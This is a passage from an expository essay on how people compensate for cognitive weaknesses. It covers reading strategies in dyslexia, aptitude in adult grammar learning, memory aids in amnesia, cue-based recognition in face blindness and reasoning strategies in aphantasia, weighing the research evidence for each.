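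If Milton is right, many autistic people still use general reasoning to get along with others, and it is still slow and tiring. But it would make up for a mismatch with the majority rather than a missing ability, much as grammar rules help someone living abroad, and the same person might not need it among people with similar minds. To test this, researchers could ask autistic adults to keep a running count of something unrelated while talking with autistic and with non-autistic partners. Their counting should get worse with both kinds of partner if an ability is missing, but mainly with non-autistic partners if the problem is a mismatch.

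## Knowledge and memory in place of a missing skill in dyslexia and adult language learning

Compensation is easier to study in reading than in autism, because psychologists can test skill with speech sounds on its own and there is little argument about whether someone has read a word correctly. Researchers dispute whether autistic people lack theory of mind, so it is hard to be sure what an autistic person with good social skills has compensated for. People with dyslexia who read well also seem to compensate differently from autistic people, depending more on what they know, such as what words mean and how they look, than on reasoning. Adults who learn a foreign language may be in a similar position, because many linguists think they have lost a child's way of picking up grammar and have to study it instead.

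### How readers decode print

The letters of an alphabet represent speech sounds. A child who sees the written word "ship" for the first time can turn the letters into three sounds (sh, i and p), run them together and recognise a word she has known by ear for years. This is called decoding. A reader who knows a few hundred links between letters and sounds can roughly pronounce almost any word, even one she has never seen. Decoding also works for invented words such as "blick", which is why researchers use them to test it. After decoding a word several times, most readers recognise it at a glance, so practised adults seldom sound words out.

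To learn which letters stand for which sounds, a child has to notice that spoken words consist of separate sounds, and most people with dyslexia find this hard. Callens, Tops and Brysbaert (2012), in *Cognitive Profile of Students Who Enter Higher Education*, tested this skill by asking students to swap the first sounds of two words, so that "Harry Potter" becomes "Parry Hotter". Many people with dyslexia also have trouble remembering a string of speech sounds for a few seconds, or naming a series of letters quickly.

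Not everyone with dyslexia has difficulty with speech sounds. *Dispelling Myths and Misunderstandings About Defining and Remediating Dyslexia* (Austin, Filderman and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the definition has changed. Under the International Dyslexia Association's 2025 version, difficulties with speech sounds are common but not universal, and the reading problem no longer has to be unexpected given the person's other abilities. A panel of 58 experts likewise concluded that trouble with speech sounds is the most common cognitive impairment in dyslexia but doesn't fully explain how individuals differ. Someone with a diagnosis who now reads well may therefore never have had trouble with speech sounds.

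### Ways round a difficult word

A man who recognises short, common words by sight but decodes badly might read the sentence "The nurse gave Mr Velasko his tablets after breakfast". After "his", he sees a longer word beginning with t. He guesses "tablets" because nurses give people tablets and the word is about the right length. "Breakfast" is easier because few words beginning with "br" could follow "after" here. He uses the sentence to narrow down the possibilities and the first letters to choose among them. This works only if he already knows the word "tablets" from speech, so context is most useful to people with a large vocabulary.

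He can also tell from the context that "Velasko" is a man's surname and that the man is probably a patient. But he can't tell which surname it is, because any would fit. If another patient on the ward is called Valesko, guessing from the general look of the word could be a dangerous mistake. A reader can get "breakfast" from either decoding or context, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other, but a new name has to be decoded, however much the reader knows about nurses and tablets.

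Analogy helps a dyslexic reader a little. "Velasko" starts like "velvet" and ends like "Tabasco", and joining the two gives a fair pronunciation. The method is less reliable where spelling is irregular (someone who reads "pint" by analogy with "mint" gets it wrong), and it still requires him to break words into parts and blend them, which is close to the skill he lacks. He could instead memorise what the whole name looks like and recognise it the next day. But visual memory can't give him the pronunciation the first time, and he has to learn every word separately, whereas decoding also works on new words. Word structure is more useful for long words than for names. A reader who knows "un-", "break" and "-able" can read "unbreakable" as three familiar pieces and also get its meaning.

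*The relationship of phonological ability, speech perception, and auditory perception* lists studies in which context, word meanings, visual memory or word structure helped people with dyslexia limit the effects of their deficit. In an experiment published in 1998, Kate Nation and Margaret Snowling had children read words in isolation and after hearing a sentence that led up to them. Children with dyslexia gained more from the sentence than younger children who read equally well. But a slow reader has more room to improve and more time to use the context, so this shows only that the children with dyslexia depended on context more, not that they were better at using it.

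The evidence for whole-word memory is less direct. *Brain Mechanisms and Reading Remediation* gives the usual argument that compensated readers probably recognise a regular word by its overall form, because they often still have trouble with the other way of reading it, turning letters into sounds. Brain imaging shows that these readers do something different, but not necessarily that they recognise whole words. In one study, people judged whether invented words rhymed. Readers with dyslexia showed less activity than other readers in some areas of the temporal lobe and more in the right frontal lobe, and only those who had compensated activated certain other right frontal and temporal areas. Nobody remembers what an invented word looks like, so this extra activity must come from something other than whole-word recognition.

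### Students who read slowly but keep up

Callens and colleagues compared 100 first-year students with dyslexia in Ghent, Belgium, with 100 students without dyslexia of the same age, sex and field of study. Belgium suits this comparison because almost anyone who finishes secondary school may enter higher education. British and American universities select on exam results, so their students with dyslexia may have high IQs only because those with lower IQs were turned away. The table gives some of the averages.

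| Test | With dyslexia | Without dyslexia | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words read correctly in one minute | 77 | 100 | 1.97 |
| Invented words read correctly | 41 | 60 | 1.59 |
| Silent reading, words per minute | 185 | 244 | 1.13 |
| Swapping first sounds, number correct | 16.7 | 18.2 | 0.70 |
| Swapping first sounds, seconds taken | 180 | 116 | 1.42 |
| Questions about a text, number correct | 19.4 | 21.6 | 0.47 |
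| Vocabulary score | 7.8 | 10.8 | 0.67 |
| Fluid IQ | 105.4 | 106.8 | 0.13 |
| Crystallised IQ | 106.7 | 111.3 | 0.55 |

The students with dyslexia had normal fluid intelligence but were far behind in reading single words and in spelling (where d was about 2). They were more slow than inaccurate. In the sound-swapping test, for instance, they got most answers right but took about 50% longer than the other students. A 60,000-word textbook would take them nearly five and a half hours to read silently, and the other students just over four.

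The students with dyslexia were also slower at arithmetic, solving 121 simple problems in five minutes compared with 145 for the other students. The gap was larger for multiplication than for subtraction. Callens and colleagues suggest that people recall multiplication facts as words, which would make them harder to retrieve for someone with a verbal weakness. Few of the students with dyslexia had mentioned a problem with arithmetic.

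The comprehension result may mainly reflect listening, because a computer read the text aloud while the students followed it. When they only listened to a recording, they did as well as everyone else (d = 0.09). Results for ordinary reading vary. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* describes studies in which the comprehension problems of childhood had shrunk or vanished by adulthood, others in which they had not, and a meta-analysis that found a smaller deficit in comprehension than in other literacy skills. An older meta-analysis, which Callens and colleagues cite, put the comprehension deficit at 1.20, almost as large as the 1.37 for reading words. Its participants were adults with reading disabilities in general, many of whom had probably compensated less well than university students.

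Researchers often report that people with compensated dyslexia understand texts normally, but this is partly true by definition. *Neural Networks for Semantic and Syntactic Prediction and Visual-Motor Statistical Learning*, for example, counts people as compensated only if they have normal comprehension and nearly normal fluency despite persistent problems with spelling patterns and speech sounds. It would be more informative to know how many people with dyslexia reach this level. The Ghent study can't show this, because all of its participants had applied for special support and had scored in the bottom tenth on at least one test of reading or spelling. *Reading subtyping of Arabic-speaking university students* cites a Finnish study in which more than half of the people with dyslexia improved their reading fluency to normal adult levels. Without tests of their speech-sound skills, nobody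 can tell how much of this improvement was compensation and how much was remediation through years of reading.

The Ghent results also suggest that rapid picture naming is less dependable for detecting dyslexia in students who read well. Callens and colleagues found clear delays in naming letters, digits and colours (d between 0.8 and 1.05), but the difference for pictures of objects was small (d = 0.24) and could have been due to chance.

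Reading less may also weaken the knowledge that compensation depends on. The students with dyslexia had smaller vocabularies. People learn many of their rarer words from print, so someone who reads less because of poor decoding learns fewer words, and context then helps them less with the next difficult text. But *Text Reading Fluency and Text Reading Comprehension* reports on university students with dyslexia who had about the same vocabulary, general knowledge and listening comprehension as skilled readers.

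### Whether a high IQ helps

If intelligence compensates for dyslexia, then among children who read equally badly, the brighter ones should have worse underlying deficits, because their intelligence would offset part of the effect on reading. *Risk and protective factors in gifted children with dyslexia* (van Viersen, de Bree and colleagues, 2015) tested this prediction in Dutch primary schools. The study compared 26 gifted children with dyslexia, whose average IQ was 132, with 33 children with dyslexia whose average IQ was 99. The gifted children read and spelled somewhat better, so the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

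The prediction failed. When asked to drop a sound from a word, such as saying *kraal* (Dutch for "bead") without the k, the gifted children gave 17.5 correct answers a minute, compared with 11.3 for the others. They also had better memory for strings of digits. The groups were equally slow at naming letters and digits. The gifted children had larger vocabularies and better visual memory, but these strengths didn't seem to be supporting their word reading.

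Van Viersen and colleagues raise the possibility that the gifted children may have scored better on the two timed tests of speech sounds because they knew more words or worked faster, not because their deficit was milder. The same problem arises when an autistic person solves a false-belief test as a logic puzzle. Naming familiar letters depends less on intelligence, and on that task the two groups had equal deficits at equal reading levels, which still gives no sign of compensation.

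Van Viersen and colleagues also studied 14 gifted children who read about as well as an average child of their age, which was poor for their IQ but too good for a dyslexia diagnosis. These children had language skills and visual memory similar to those of the gifted children with dyslexia, so an advantage in these general strengths does not seem to explain why they read better. The researchers attribute the better reading to a milder deficit, and the average scores are consistent with this. But the statistical evidence supported a milder deficit and an equal one almost equally, and the group had only 14 children, so the explanation remains uncertain.

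All of these tests used isolated words, so readers had no sentence to draw on. Intelligence might help more with connected text. *Literacy Profiles in Twice-Exceptional Preadolescents with Intellectual Giftedness and Dyslexia* (Alonso Benito, Pérez Sánchez and Bueno Villaverde, 2026) compared 39 gifted Spanish pupils with dyslexia to 39 non-gifted pupils with dyslexia and 55 gifted pupils without dyslexia. The gifted pupils with dyslexia had the lowest average of the three groups in reading invented words, although the difference between them and the other pupils with dyslexia could be due to chance. But they had the highest average in understanding texts, well above the other pupils with dyslexia.

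Alonso Benito and colleagues describe this as masking rather than compensation, because the basic reading difficulties were still there. But by Livingston and Happé's definition, compensation always leaves the deficit in place, so good comprehension despite poor decoding could well qualify. A more serious doubt is that the gifted pupils may not have used their intelligence to get round the decoding problem. They were also better at understanding texts that an examiner read aloud to them. Perhaps they decoded slowly but well enough, which is easier in Spanish because its spelling is regular, and then understood the text as well as they understand speech. A researcher could check this by testing whether, among children with equally poor decoding, the brighter ones have a smaller gap between listening and reading comprehension. All the pupils came from one private assessment centre, so they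 may not represent children whose good comprehension kept anyone from noticing a problem.

Brain imaging results are similar to those of the word-reading tests. *The brain basis of the phonological deficit in dyslexia* (2011) reports scans of 131 children while they processed speech sounds. Poor readers showed reduced activity in the same areas at the back of the left hemisphere whether their IQs were high or low. But *Does IQ affect the functional brain network involved in pseudoword reading* points out that a shared deficit is compatible with compensation elsewhere in the brain, and suggests that brighter poor readers may recruit additional regions that serve attention and executive function. Hancock (2016), in *Shared temporoparietal dysfunction in dyslexia and typical readers with discrepantly high IQ*, found some of the same abnormal activity in people who read normally but less well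 than their IQ would predict. Their intelligence could have kept a dyslexic deficit from showing, or they could be average readers with average skill at handling speech sounds, who stand out only because their other abilities are so high.

A few results do support compensation for single words. *Integrating Cognitive Factors and Eye Movement Data in Reading Predictive Models* cites research in which poor readers with high IQs had *more* severe problems with speech sounds, as the theory predicts. But it also cites several studies and meta-analyses that found no systematic effect of IQ on how well poor readers read. According to the International Dyslexia Association's *Time to Revisit Reading Discrepancies in Twice Exceptional Students?*, poor readers also benefit about equally from reading lessons whatever their IQ. The best-supported view is that intelligence does little to help people decode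 words, but that verbal ability helps them understand a text once they can read enough of its words.

### Adults who learn grammar by analysis

Small children pick up the grammar of the language around them without studying it. Most people who start a language after their mid-teens go on making mistakes for the rest of their lives. According to the critical period hypothesis, this happens because a special capacity for learning language fades at some age. The linguist Robert Bley-Vroman added that adults instead learn by treating the language as a problem to solve. If he is right, adult learners use general reasoning in place of a dedicated ability, and those who are best at analysis should get closest to a native speaker's grammar.

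*The Robustness of Critical Period Effects in Second Language Acquisition* (DeKeyser, 2000) tested this with 57 Hungarian immigrants who had arrived in the United States between the ages of 1 and 40 and had lived there for an average of 34 years. They listened to 200 recorded English sentences and marked each as correct or incorrect. They then took a verbal aptitude test in Hungarian by identifying the roles that words play in sentences. Such tests are related to general intelligence, and scores on an English version correlated at 0.56 with scores on a broad test of mental abilities.

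Grammar scores fell with age of arrival (a correlation of −0.63), and the two age groups hardly overlapped. Of the 15 people who had arrived before they were 16, 14 scored above 180. Of the 42 who had arrived later, only six scored above 175. Five of these six had aptitude scores of 6 or more (11, 10, 8, 7 and 6), which DeKeyser counted as high, and the other scored 3. The average for the whole sample was 4.7. Aptitude correlated with grammar at 0.33 among all the late arrivals, but at only 0.07 among the early arrivals. DeKeyser concluded that an adult needs high verbal ability to come near a native level, but that having it doesn't guarantee success.

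The person with an aptitude score of 3 seems to contradict this conclusion. DeKeyser points out that he was doing postdoctoral research in the natural sciences and must have had good analytical ability despite his score. That is probably true, but a theory is hard to refute if its author can set aside the test when a result doesn't fit. The aptitude test was also noisy. Each of its 20 questions had five possible answers, so somebody who guessed every time would score 4 on average, and about one guesser in five would reach 6. The immigrants' average was barely above chance, although Hungarian high-school pupils had got about half the same questions right. This much noise would normally make a real effect look smaller, so aptitude could matter more than the correlation of 0.33 suggests, but the test is a poor basis for deciding which individuals had high ability.

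The contrast between early and late arrivals is also uncertain. Nearly all the early arrivals had close to full marks in grammar, so there was little variation for aptitude to explain. There were also only 15 of them, so the difference between 0.07 and 0.33 could easily be chance. In 2008, Niclas Abrahamsson and Kenneth Hyltenstam studied 42 people who spoke Swedish as a second language at a nearly native level. They too found that the late starters who could match native speakers had high language aptitude. Unlike DeKeyser, they found that aptitude also had a small effect in people who started as children. Since they chose people who had already succeeded, their study can't show how many gifted adults try and fail.

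DeKeyser has better evidence for how the late learners did it. Some rules, including basic word order and the difference between "he" and "she", gave almost none of the immigrants trouble, whatever their age on arrival. Hungarian doesn't distinguish "he" from "she" and has fairly free word order, so they can't have carried these rules over from their first language. DeKeyser's explanation is that mistakes with them are easy to notice. A sentence that begins with its verb, such as "Bites the dog", sounds wrong immediately, and native speakers tend to correct someone who calls a woman "he". Late arrivals had much more trouble with articles, some plurals and questions such as "What Martha is bringing to the party?", where the mistake is in the middle of the sentence. This is the pattern one would expect if adults learn by analysis, because they can only analyse what they notice.

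An earlier laboratory experiment by Arthur Reber and colleagues had a similar result. People studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules. Looking for the rules helped them learn more than simply studying the strings, but only when the experimenters arranged the strings so that the similarities stood out. Otherwise, it made them do worse. Deliberate analysis therefore helps people learn some kinds of pattern but can hinder them with others.

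Even the successful late learners may have been less like native speakers than their scores suggest. The test used fairly simple sentences and no time pressure, so people could reason about each one. DeKeyser accepts that a subtler test might have shown that they fell short of native speakers. He describes an English teacher in Egypt who had studied Latin and paid close attention to word endings from the beginning. After 26 years there, she did very well on tests of the local Arabic, but by DeKeyser's reading not as well as a native speaker. In 2009, Abrahamsson and Hyltenstam gave a long series of demanding tests to people who could pass for native speakers of Swedish. None of those who had started learning after the age of 12 performed like a native speaker on all of them.

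The dispute about age effects bears on whether adults have lost anything they need to compensate for. Hakuta (2003), in *Critical Period in Second-Language Acquisition*, gives two explanations other than a critical period for why older immigrants do worse. They may have had less schooling in the new language, and in one earlier study the effect of age disappeared once the researchers controlled for education. Memory and other mental abilities also decline gradually with age. On either explanation, adults might use the same learning mechanisms as children, but with less help or less efficiently. Hakuta and his colleagues used US census data on 2.3 million immigrants and found that the older people were when they arrived, the lower they rated their own English, with no sudden drop. In DeKeyser's sample, years of schooling had almost no relation to grammar scores, which counts against the schooling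 explanation, at least for these immigrants.

Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker published a much larger test of grammar in 2018, an online quiz that about 670,000 people took. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays high until about 17 and then falls sharply. Frans van der Slik and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found a steadier decline that varied with how people had learned the language. Nobody in this debate doubts that people who start later usually end up with worse grammar. But if the decline is gradual, late learners may be combining a weakened ability to learn grammar with analysis, so their success would be only partly compensation. The quiz didn't measure aptitude, so it can't show whether the exceptional late learners were good analysts.

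### Declarative memory as a general substitute

Storing whole words and learning grammar rules both depend on declarative memory, which is memory for facts, events and words. It can hold almost any kind of content, sometimes after one exposure. By contrast, we acquire skills and habits through procedural memory, gradually and with practice. In 2015, Michael Ullman and Mariel Pullman proposed that declarative memory compensates for weaknesses in other systems in dyslexia, autism, Tourette syndrome, obsessive-compulsive disorder and developmental language disorder (in which children have lasting trouble with spoken language). For example, autistic people might compensate by memorising social rules.

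The proposal is most detailed for grammar. Ullman holds that people normally learn the rules for combining words through procedural memory. *The relation between receptive grammar and procedural, declarative, and working memory* explains how declarative memory might partly substitute for it. A child could memorise "walked" as a single unit instead of adding "-ed" to "walk", or learn the rule explicitly, as adults do in a language class. Neither method covers all of grammar, though. *Working, declarative and procedural memory in specific language impairment* suggests that declarative memory may work especially poorly when words that depend on each other are far apart. In "The dog that chased the cats is tired", for instance, someone who relies on familiar phrases might say "the cats are", making the verb agree with "cats" instead of "dog".

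One memory system can sometimes take over from another. Rats can find their way through a maze by remembering where things are, which depends on the hippocampus, or by learning which way to turn, which depends on the striatum. There is also evidence that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages procedural memory, use declarative memory for some tasks instead. But Livingston and Happé warn against applying findings from adults with brain damage to conditions present from birth. A stroke may leave the rest of the brain intact, whereas in autism the whole brain may have developed differently, including the system that is supposed to compensate.

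For developmental conditions, researchers first have to show that declarative memory is intact. *Learning and Overnight Retention in Declarative Memory in Specific Language Impairment* noted in 2017 that researchers had studied declarative memory much less than procedural memory. Children with developmental language disorder consistently learn word lists less well than other children, which seems to count against the proposal. Its supporters reply that these tests also require working memory, the ability to hold sounds in mind for a few seconds, which is often impaired in these children. *Neural patterns elicited by lexical processing in adolescents with specific language impairment* reports that these children score within the normal range on standard vocabulary tests, but that their knowledge of word meanings seems less rich in experiments.

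The evidence that people use declarative memory to compensate is weaker. *Enhanced Recognition Memory after Incidental Encoding in Children with Developmental Dyslexia* reports that children with dyslexia were better than other children at recognising things they had seen but had not tried to memorise. If this memory helped them to read, the children with dyslexia who had the best memories should have been the best readers in their group, and the children without dyslexia should have shown no such link. The results didn't clearly show this pattern. One small study can't refute the proposal, but a child with dyslexia can have a good memory without it making up for their poor reading.

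Invented words might test this better, as they do for reading. A child who has memorised "walked" and "jumped" as whole units may use familiar verbs correctly, but she should have trouble with a made-up verb such as "blick" because she has no stored past tense for it. A child who has learned the rule explicitly should produce "blicked" but take longer, especially while doing something else.

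## External aids and changed strategies in amnesia, face blindness and absent mental imagery

Declarative memory may help people with dyslexia to read and adults to learn grammar, but a brain injury can destroy most of it. A person with amnesia can often still reason, talk and learn new habits, but forgets what happened a few minutes ago. Notes and alarms can make daily life much easier without improving the person's memory. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, identify others by hair, voice and place, which is less reliable than recognizing faces. People with aphantasia cannot form mental pictures at will, yet they do about as well as other people on many tests that seem to require them. Researchers disagree about whether they are compensating.

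### How J.C. organised his life

Wilson, J.C. and Hughes (1997), in *Coping with amnesia*, describe J.C., who was studying law at Cambridge when he became amnesic at 20 after a weak spot in an artery at the back of his brain burst. When he arrived for rehabilitation, he could not remember anything from one minute to the next. The account draws on notes that he, his aunt and his clinical psychologist kept over ten years, during which he built and kept refining a system of memory aids.

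J.C. used a pocket tape recorder to capture information immediately, a journal and a personal organiser to store it, and an alarm watch to remind him to look at it again. For example, if a customer asks him on Monday to deliver a chair at two o'clock on Thursday, he has to record the request at once, because within a minute or two he will have forgotten it and won't know there was anything to record. That evening he plays back the tape and copies the delivery into the organiser. On Thursday the alarm prompts him to read the entry, and he delivers the chair. He then has to cross out the entry, or he might read it later and try to deliver the chair again.

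With this system, J.C. eventually lived alone and worked for himself repairing furniture. His reasoning must have helped, since he had to work out what he was likely to forget and how to remind himself of it. Improving the system was harder than designing it, because a person with amnesia cannot recall how his notes failed last month unless he or someone else wrote that down.

None of this restored his memory. In Livingston and Happé's terms, the notes were shallow compensation. He could read what he had done the day before, but much as he might read about somebody else's day. He did not become a lawyer either, and notes would be a poor substitute for memory in that work. A lawyer who reads a new case is reminded of an old one without trying, whereas somebody who relies on notes first has to suspect that there is something to look up. The same problem arises in conversation. When a friend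 mentions her sister, most people remember that the sister has been ill and ask how she is. J.C. might have had the illness in his journal, but the friend's remark would not have prompted him to check.

Woodberry (2018) tried a memory aid that captures much that a diary leaves out. Six people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease wore a small camera that recorded significant events, to help them recall those events later. But if a patient can then describe a birthday party, it is hard to tell whether the pictures revived her memory of the party or she only learned what the pictures show.

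### Who uses memory aids, and how much they help

J.C.'s success may be unusual. Wilson and Watson (1996), in *A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour*, used a long-term follow-up of people with damaged memories to find out who became independent. Age, the severity of the memory loss and the presence of other cognitive problems all mattered. J.C.'s memory loss was severe, but he was young and had few other problems.

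For *Who makes good use of memory aids?*, Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2003) interviewed 101 people with memory problems after a brain injury, along with their carers. The people with memory problems who used more aids tended to be more independent. Most relied on calendars, wall charts and notebooks, and few used electronic organisers. The best predictors of using aids were age, time since the injury, the number of aids used before it, and a measure of attention.

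None of these four predictors is a measure of intelligence, which suggests that for most people the obstacle is acquiring and keeping up the habit of using an aid. Intelligence may still matter for some aids, since a system like J.C.'s requires a lot of reasoning, though a wall calendar requires little. Someone who kept a diary before the injury has an advantage because amnesia usually spares procedural memory. Even a person who can't remember being taught to check a notebook can get used to checking it. Here procedural memory makes up for declarative memory, the reverse of what Ullman and Pullman propose.

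Clinicians can build such habits on purpose. In *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, Kime, Lamb and Wilson describe a 24-year-old woman who entered a day programme 20 months after her injury. She could not remember what she had worn the day before, and after two weeks there she still could not find the toilet. Her therapists gave her a system of external cues that drew on procedural memory. She needed a team of professionals to set this up, whereas J.C. did much of the work himself.

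Electronic reminders remove one of the hardest steps, which is remembering to look. In the 1990s, Barbara Wilson and her colleagues tested NeuroPage, a pager that beeped and displayed reminders, such as to take medicine. Somebody else could schedule the messages in advance, so the user only had to read them and act. In a pilot study of 15 people with brain injuries, the share of everyday tasks they carried out rose from 37 per cent to about 85 per cent. After they gave the pager back, the share fell only to about 74 per cent. A randomised trial of 143 people followed in 2001. More than 80 per cent of those who completed the trial did significantly better with the pager than before, and most of these were still doing better seven weeks after returning it.

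The benefit outlasted the pager, most likely because a reminder at the same time every day turns a task into a habit, so people went on taking their pills after breakfast. If so, the benefit should last for daily tasks but not for a single dental appointment, which can't become a habit.

Jamieson, Cullen and colleagues repeated the survey ten years later with 81 people and reported in *Technological memory aid use by people with acquired brain injury* that ten of 18 aids had become more common. The technology also seems to have kept working as it moved from pagers to phones. In 2014, Jamieson's group pooled seven studies of devices that prompt people to act and found a large average benefit (d = 1.27). All seven measured whether people did what they had planned to do, which is the part of memory that an alarm can most easily replace.

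### Recognising people without their faces

Some people become face-blind after a brain injury, but many more have developmental prosopagnosia, which is apparently lifelong and occurs in people with normal eyesight and no other condition that explains it. They can see that they are looking at a face, and often whether it is young or old, but they can't identify the person from it.

People with face blindness recognise others by whatever other cues they can use. *Face Blindness in Children and Current Interventions* lists voice, hairstyle, glasses, clothing, jewellery, physical defects and ways of moving. Place is especially useful because it narrows down the possibilities, much as a sentence does for a dyslexic reader guessing a word. A red-haired man behind the third desk in the office is almost certainly the colleague who sits there, but he is much harder to identify at a swimming pool,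 where his hair is wet and he has no desk.

In *Why can people with developmental prosopagnosia recognise some familiar faces?*, Portch, Wignall and Bate (2023) asked 23 face-blind adults how well such clues worked. All of them could identify at least a few people this way, but none could identify everyone they ought to know. Only one said the clues never led to a mistake. The others failed mostly when someone was out of context or had a new hairstyle. Most said they always or often lost the ability to identify a person they did not see regularly.

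They also mistook strangers for people they knew, often because of similar hair and clothing. One called the process "a case of informed guessing". Another had become so anxious about mistakes that she rarely greeted people first. Recognizing people this way therefore involves embarrassment and avoidance as well as effort, and a person who avoids greeting others may seem cold to those who don't know the reason.

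These clues also complicate diagnosis. Clinics often test for prosopagnosia with photographs of celebrities. Portch and colleagues cite results in which people with confirmed prosopagnosia scored between 10 and 74 per cent, and two more scored in the normal range. Some may have milder deficits, but a person can also recognise a famous photograph without recognising the face in it. When the researchers gave their 23 volunteers a celebrity test and asked them to explain their answers, such clues accounted for most of the correct ones. Sixteen volunteers could recognise at least some familiar faces without the clues, though some did so far more often than others.

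*Developmental prosopagnosia and adaptative compensatory strategies* describes a single case with the same gap. The woman could not match any pair of photographs of the same stranger taken from different angles or with different expressions, but she got only one pair wrong when the faces were celebrities'. Her experience of the famous faces apparently made up for her weakness in matching faces.

### Face recognition and general intelligence

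Unlike most mental abilities, face recognition hardly correlates with the others. Much of the evidence comes from the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn several faces and then pick them out, in new views and lighting, from strangers' faces. According to *Face recognition*, a review by the psychologist Jeremy Wilmer and his colleagues, scores on the test have an average correlation of 0.01 with IQ. They share only 3 per cent of their variation with memory for pairs of words and 7 per cent with memory for abstract art.

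Other estimates are a little higher. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* reports that IQ explains 3 or 4 per cent of the differences in how well people identify faces, a correlation of 0.17 to 0.20. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* warns that many studies used university students or very short intelligence tests, either of which can hide a real relationship. But even a correlation of 0.20 is far lower than the correlation between most pairs of mental tests.

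Twin studies suggest that the separation between face recognition and general intelligence is partly genetic. Wilmer, Germine and colleagues (2010), in *Human face recognition ability is specific and highly heritable*, compared 164 pairs of identical twins with 125 pairs of fraternal twins. *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?* reports that the scores of identical twins correlated at 0.70 and those of fraternal twins at 0.29, which points to genes more than to a shared home. Shakeshaft and Plomin (2015), in *Genetic specificity of face recognition*, tested whether the same genes also affect intelligence. In a study of more than 2,000 twins, they found that the genetic influences on face recognition were almost entirely specific to it.

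The Cambridge photographs leave out hair and clothing and come with no voice or familiar place, so a clever person has little to reason about. In everyday life, a person can also identify a colleague by voice or by desk. The low correlation therefore shows that intelligence doesn't make people better at perceiving faces, but it leaves open whether intelligence makes face-blind people better at using other clues. To find out, researchers would have to compare brighter and less bright people with equally severe prosopagnosia.

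### What training achieves

One kind of training teaches people with face blindness to describe faces in words. *Face processing improvements in prosopagnosia*, a review of 50 years of attempts, describes an eight-year-old boy, AL, who learned five facts about each of 17 people he knew: their age, their sex and three distinctive features, such as wide nostrils, freckles or high curved eyebrows. After 14 practice sessions in a month, he recognised the faces better, including from new angles and without hair. A four-year-old girl, K, made similar progress with the same method. Before training she had looked mainly at the outside of faces, and afterwards she looked more at the eyes, nose and mouth.

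AL's method suits a small, fixed set of people and gets harder to use with more. Suppose that each feature occurs in one person in ten and that the features are unrelated. One person in 1,000 will have any particular three of them. A mix-up is unlikely among 17 acquaintances, but among 5,000 strangers at a railway station, about five will fit the description of any one acquaintance. Adding features would help, but each one takes time to check, and a face passing in the street is visible for only a few seconds. AL would also have to learn the features of an eighteenth person separately, just as someone who learns words by sight has to learn each new word separately.

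Other training tries to repair the weak ability itself. In 2014, Joseph DeGutis and colleagues had 24 adults with developmental prosopagnosia spend three weeks practising judgements that require seeing a face as a whole. They improved at telling apart faces seen from the front and reported modest gains in daily life. Practice seems to reduce the weakness somewhat but does not eliminate it.

### Rotating shapes without picturing them

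People with aphantasia know what an apple looks like, but when they try to picture one, nothing appears. Researchers usually identify them with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to imagine 16 things and rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as seeing). *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024) reports that under 1 per cent of people give the lowest rating every time, and about 4 per cent count as having aphantasia under looser definitions.

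For decades, psychologists measured mental imagery partly with a mental rotation test, in which people see two drawings of block shapes and decide whether one is a rotated copy of the other or its mirror image. Most people say they turn one shape in their minds until it lines up with the other. They take longer when the angle between the shapes is larger, as you would expect if they were turning a mental image. People without mental imagery should therefore do badly on the test.

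In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) tested a large group of aphantasic people on the block shapes and on human figures, for which they had to say which hand held an object. On both tasks they were slower than the controls but more accurate. Most controls reported rotating the object, while most aphantasic people reported analytic strategies. One such strategy for the human figures, from Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* (2024), is to reason that a figure with its back to the viewer has its right hand on the viewer's right.

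The aphantasic group seems to have used reasoning in place of imagery and done better, though more slowly, but people who take longer over a test are likely to make fewer mistakes anyway. Kay and colleagues found that faster aphantasic people were also more accurate, while faster controls were less accurate. Hurrying therefore doesn't explain the differences in accuracy within the aphantasic group. The group as a whole may still have been more careful than the controls, perhaps because its members had volunteered for a study about their own condition.

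Newer results give less support to the idea that aphantasic people are more accurate. Paul, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of mental rotation in aphantasia*, gave people a block test in a brain scanner. The aphantasic people were as fast as the controls at every angle and as accurate up to 100 degrees, but less accurate at 150 degrees. They also showed more activity in frontal and parietal regions. The researchers take this as a sign of compensation through cognitive control, but such activity is as hard to interpret here as in dyslexia. The results come from a conference poster and still need to be confirmed in a full study.

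In *Multimodal mental comparisons in those with and without aphantasia*, Suggate, Milton and Tree (2026) asked 48 aphantasic people and 95 others questions such as whether a lemon or an avocado is rounder, or whether a train or a car is louder. The aphantasic people got 96 per cent right and the others 93 per cent. The aphantasic people took 1.85 seconds on average and the others 1.78, a difference that could easily be chance. When asked how they had done it, 49 per cent of the aphantasic people described reasoning from facts, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Among the others, 71 per cent described using imagery.

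Again, the groups differed in more than imagery. The aphantasic people came from a research database on imagery, while the others were students or recruited through an online platform, so the aphantasic people may have cared more about doing well. More of them also had postgraduate degrees, though adjusting for education made no real difference. No strategy the aphantasic people reported was associated with better or faster answers. Suggate and colleagues had predicted that people who reason from stored facts would do equally well with sights, sounds and textures, but the aphantasic people, like everyone else, did best with sights and worst with textures. They may use some sensory information without noticing it, or facts about texture may be harder to recall.

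### Whether aphantasic people are compensating

The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks most of these results have been misunderstood. *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* (Phillips, 2025) distinguishes object imagery, which contains colour, brightness and the look of surfaces, from spatial imagery, which contains only positions, directions and shapes that a person could also know by touch. Phillips proposes that many aphantasic people lack object imagery but have spatial imagery, and that mental rotation needs only spatial imagery. On this view, they do well on the test because they never lacked the ability it requires.

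Phillips uses the same idea to explain the physical evidence. Most people's pupils shrink a little when they imagine something bright, and their skin shows signs of fear when they read a frightening story. Aphantasic people show neither response, so they aren't just describing ordinary imagery differently. But brightness and vivid scenes belong to object imagery, so these tests don't measure spatial imagery. The standard questionnaire doesn't measure it either, because it asks people to compare their images with normal vision.

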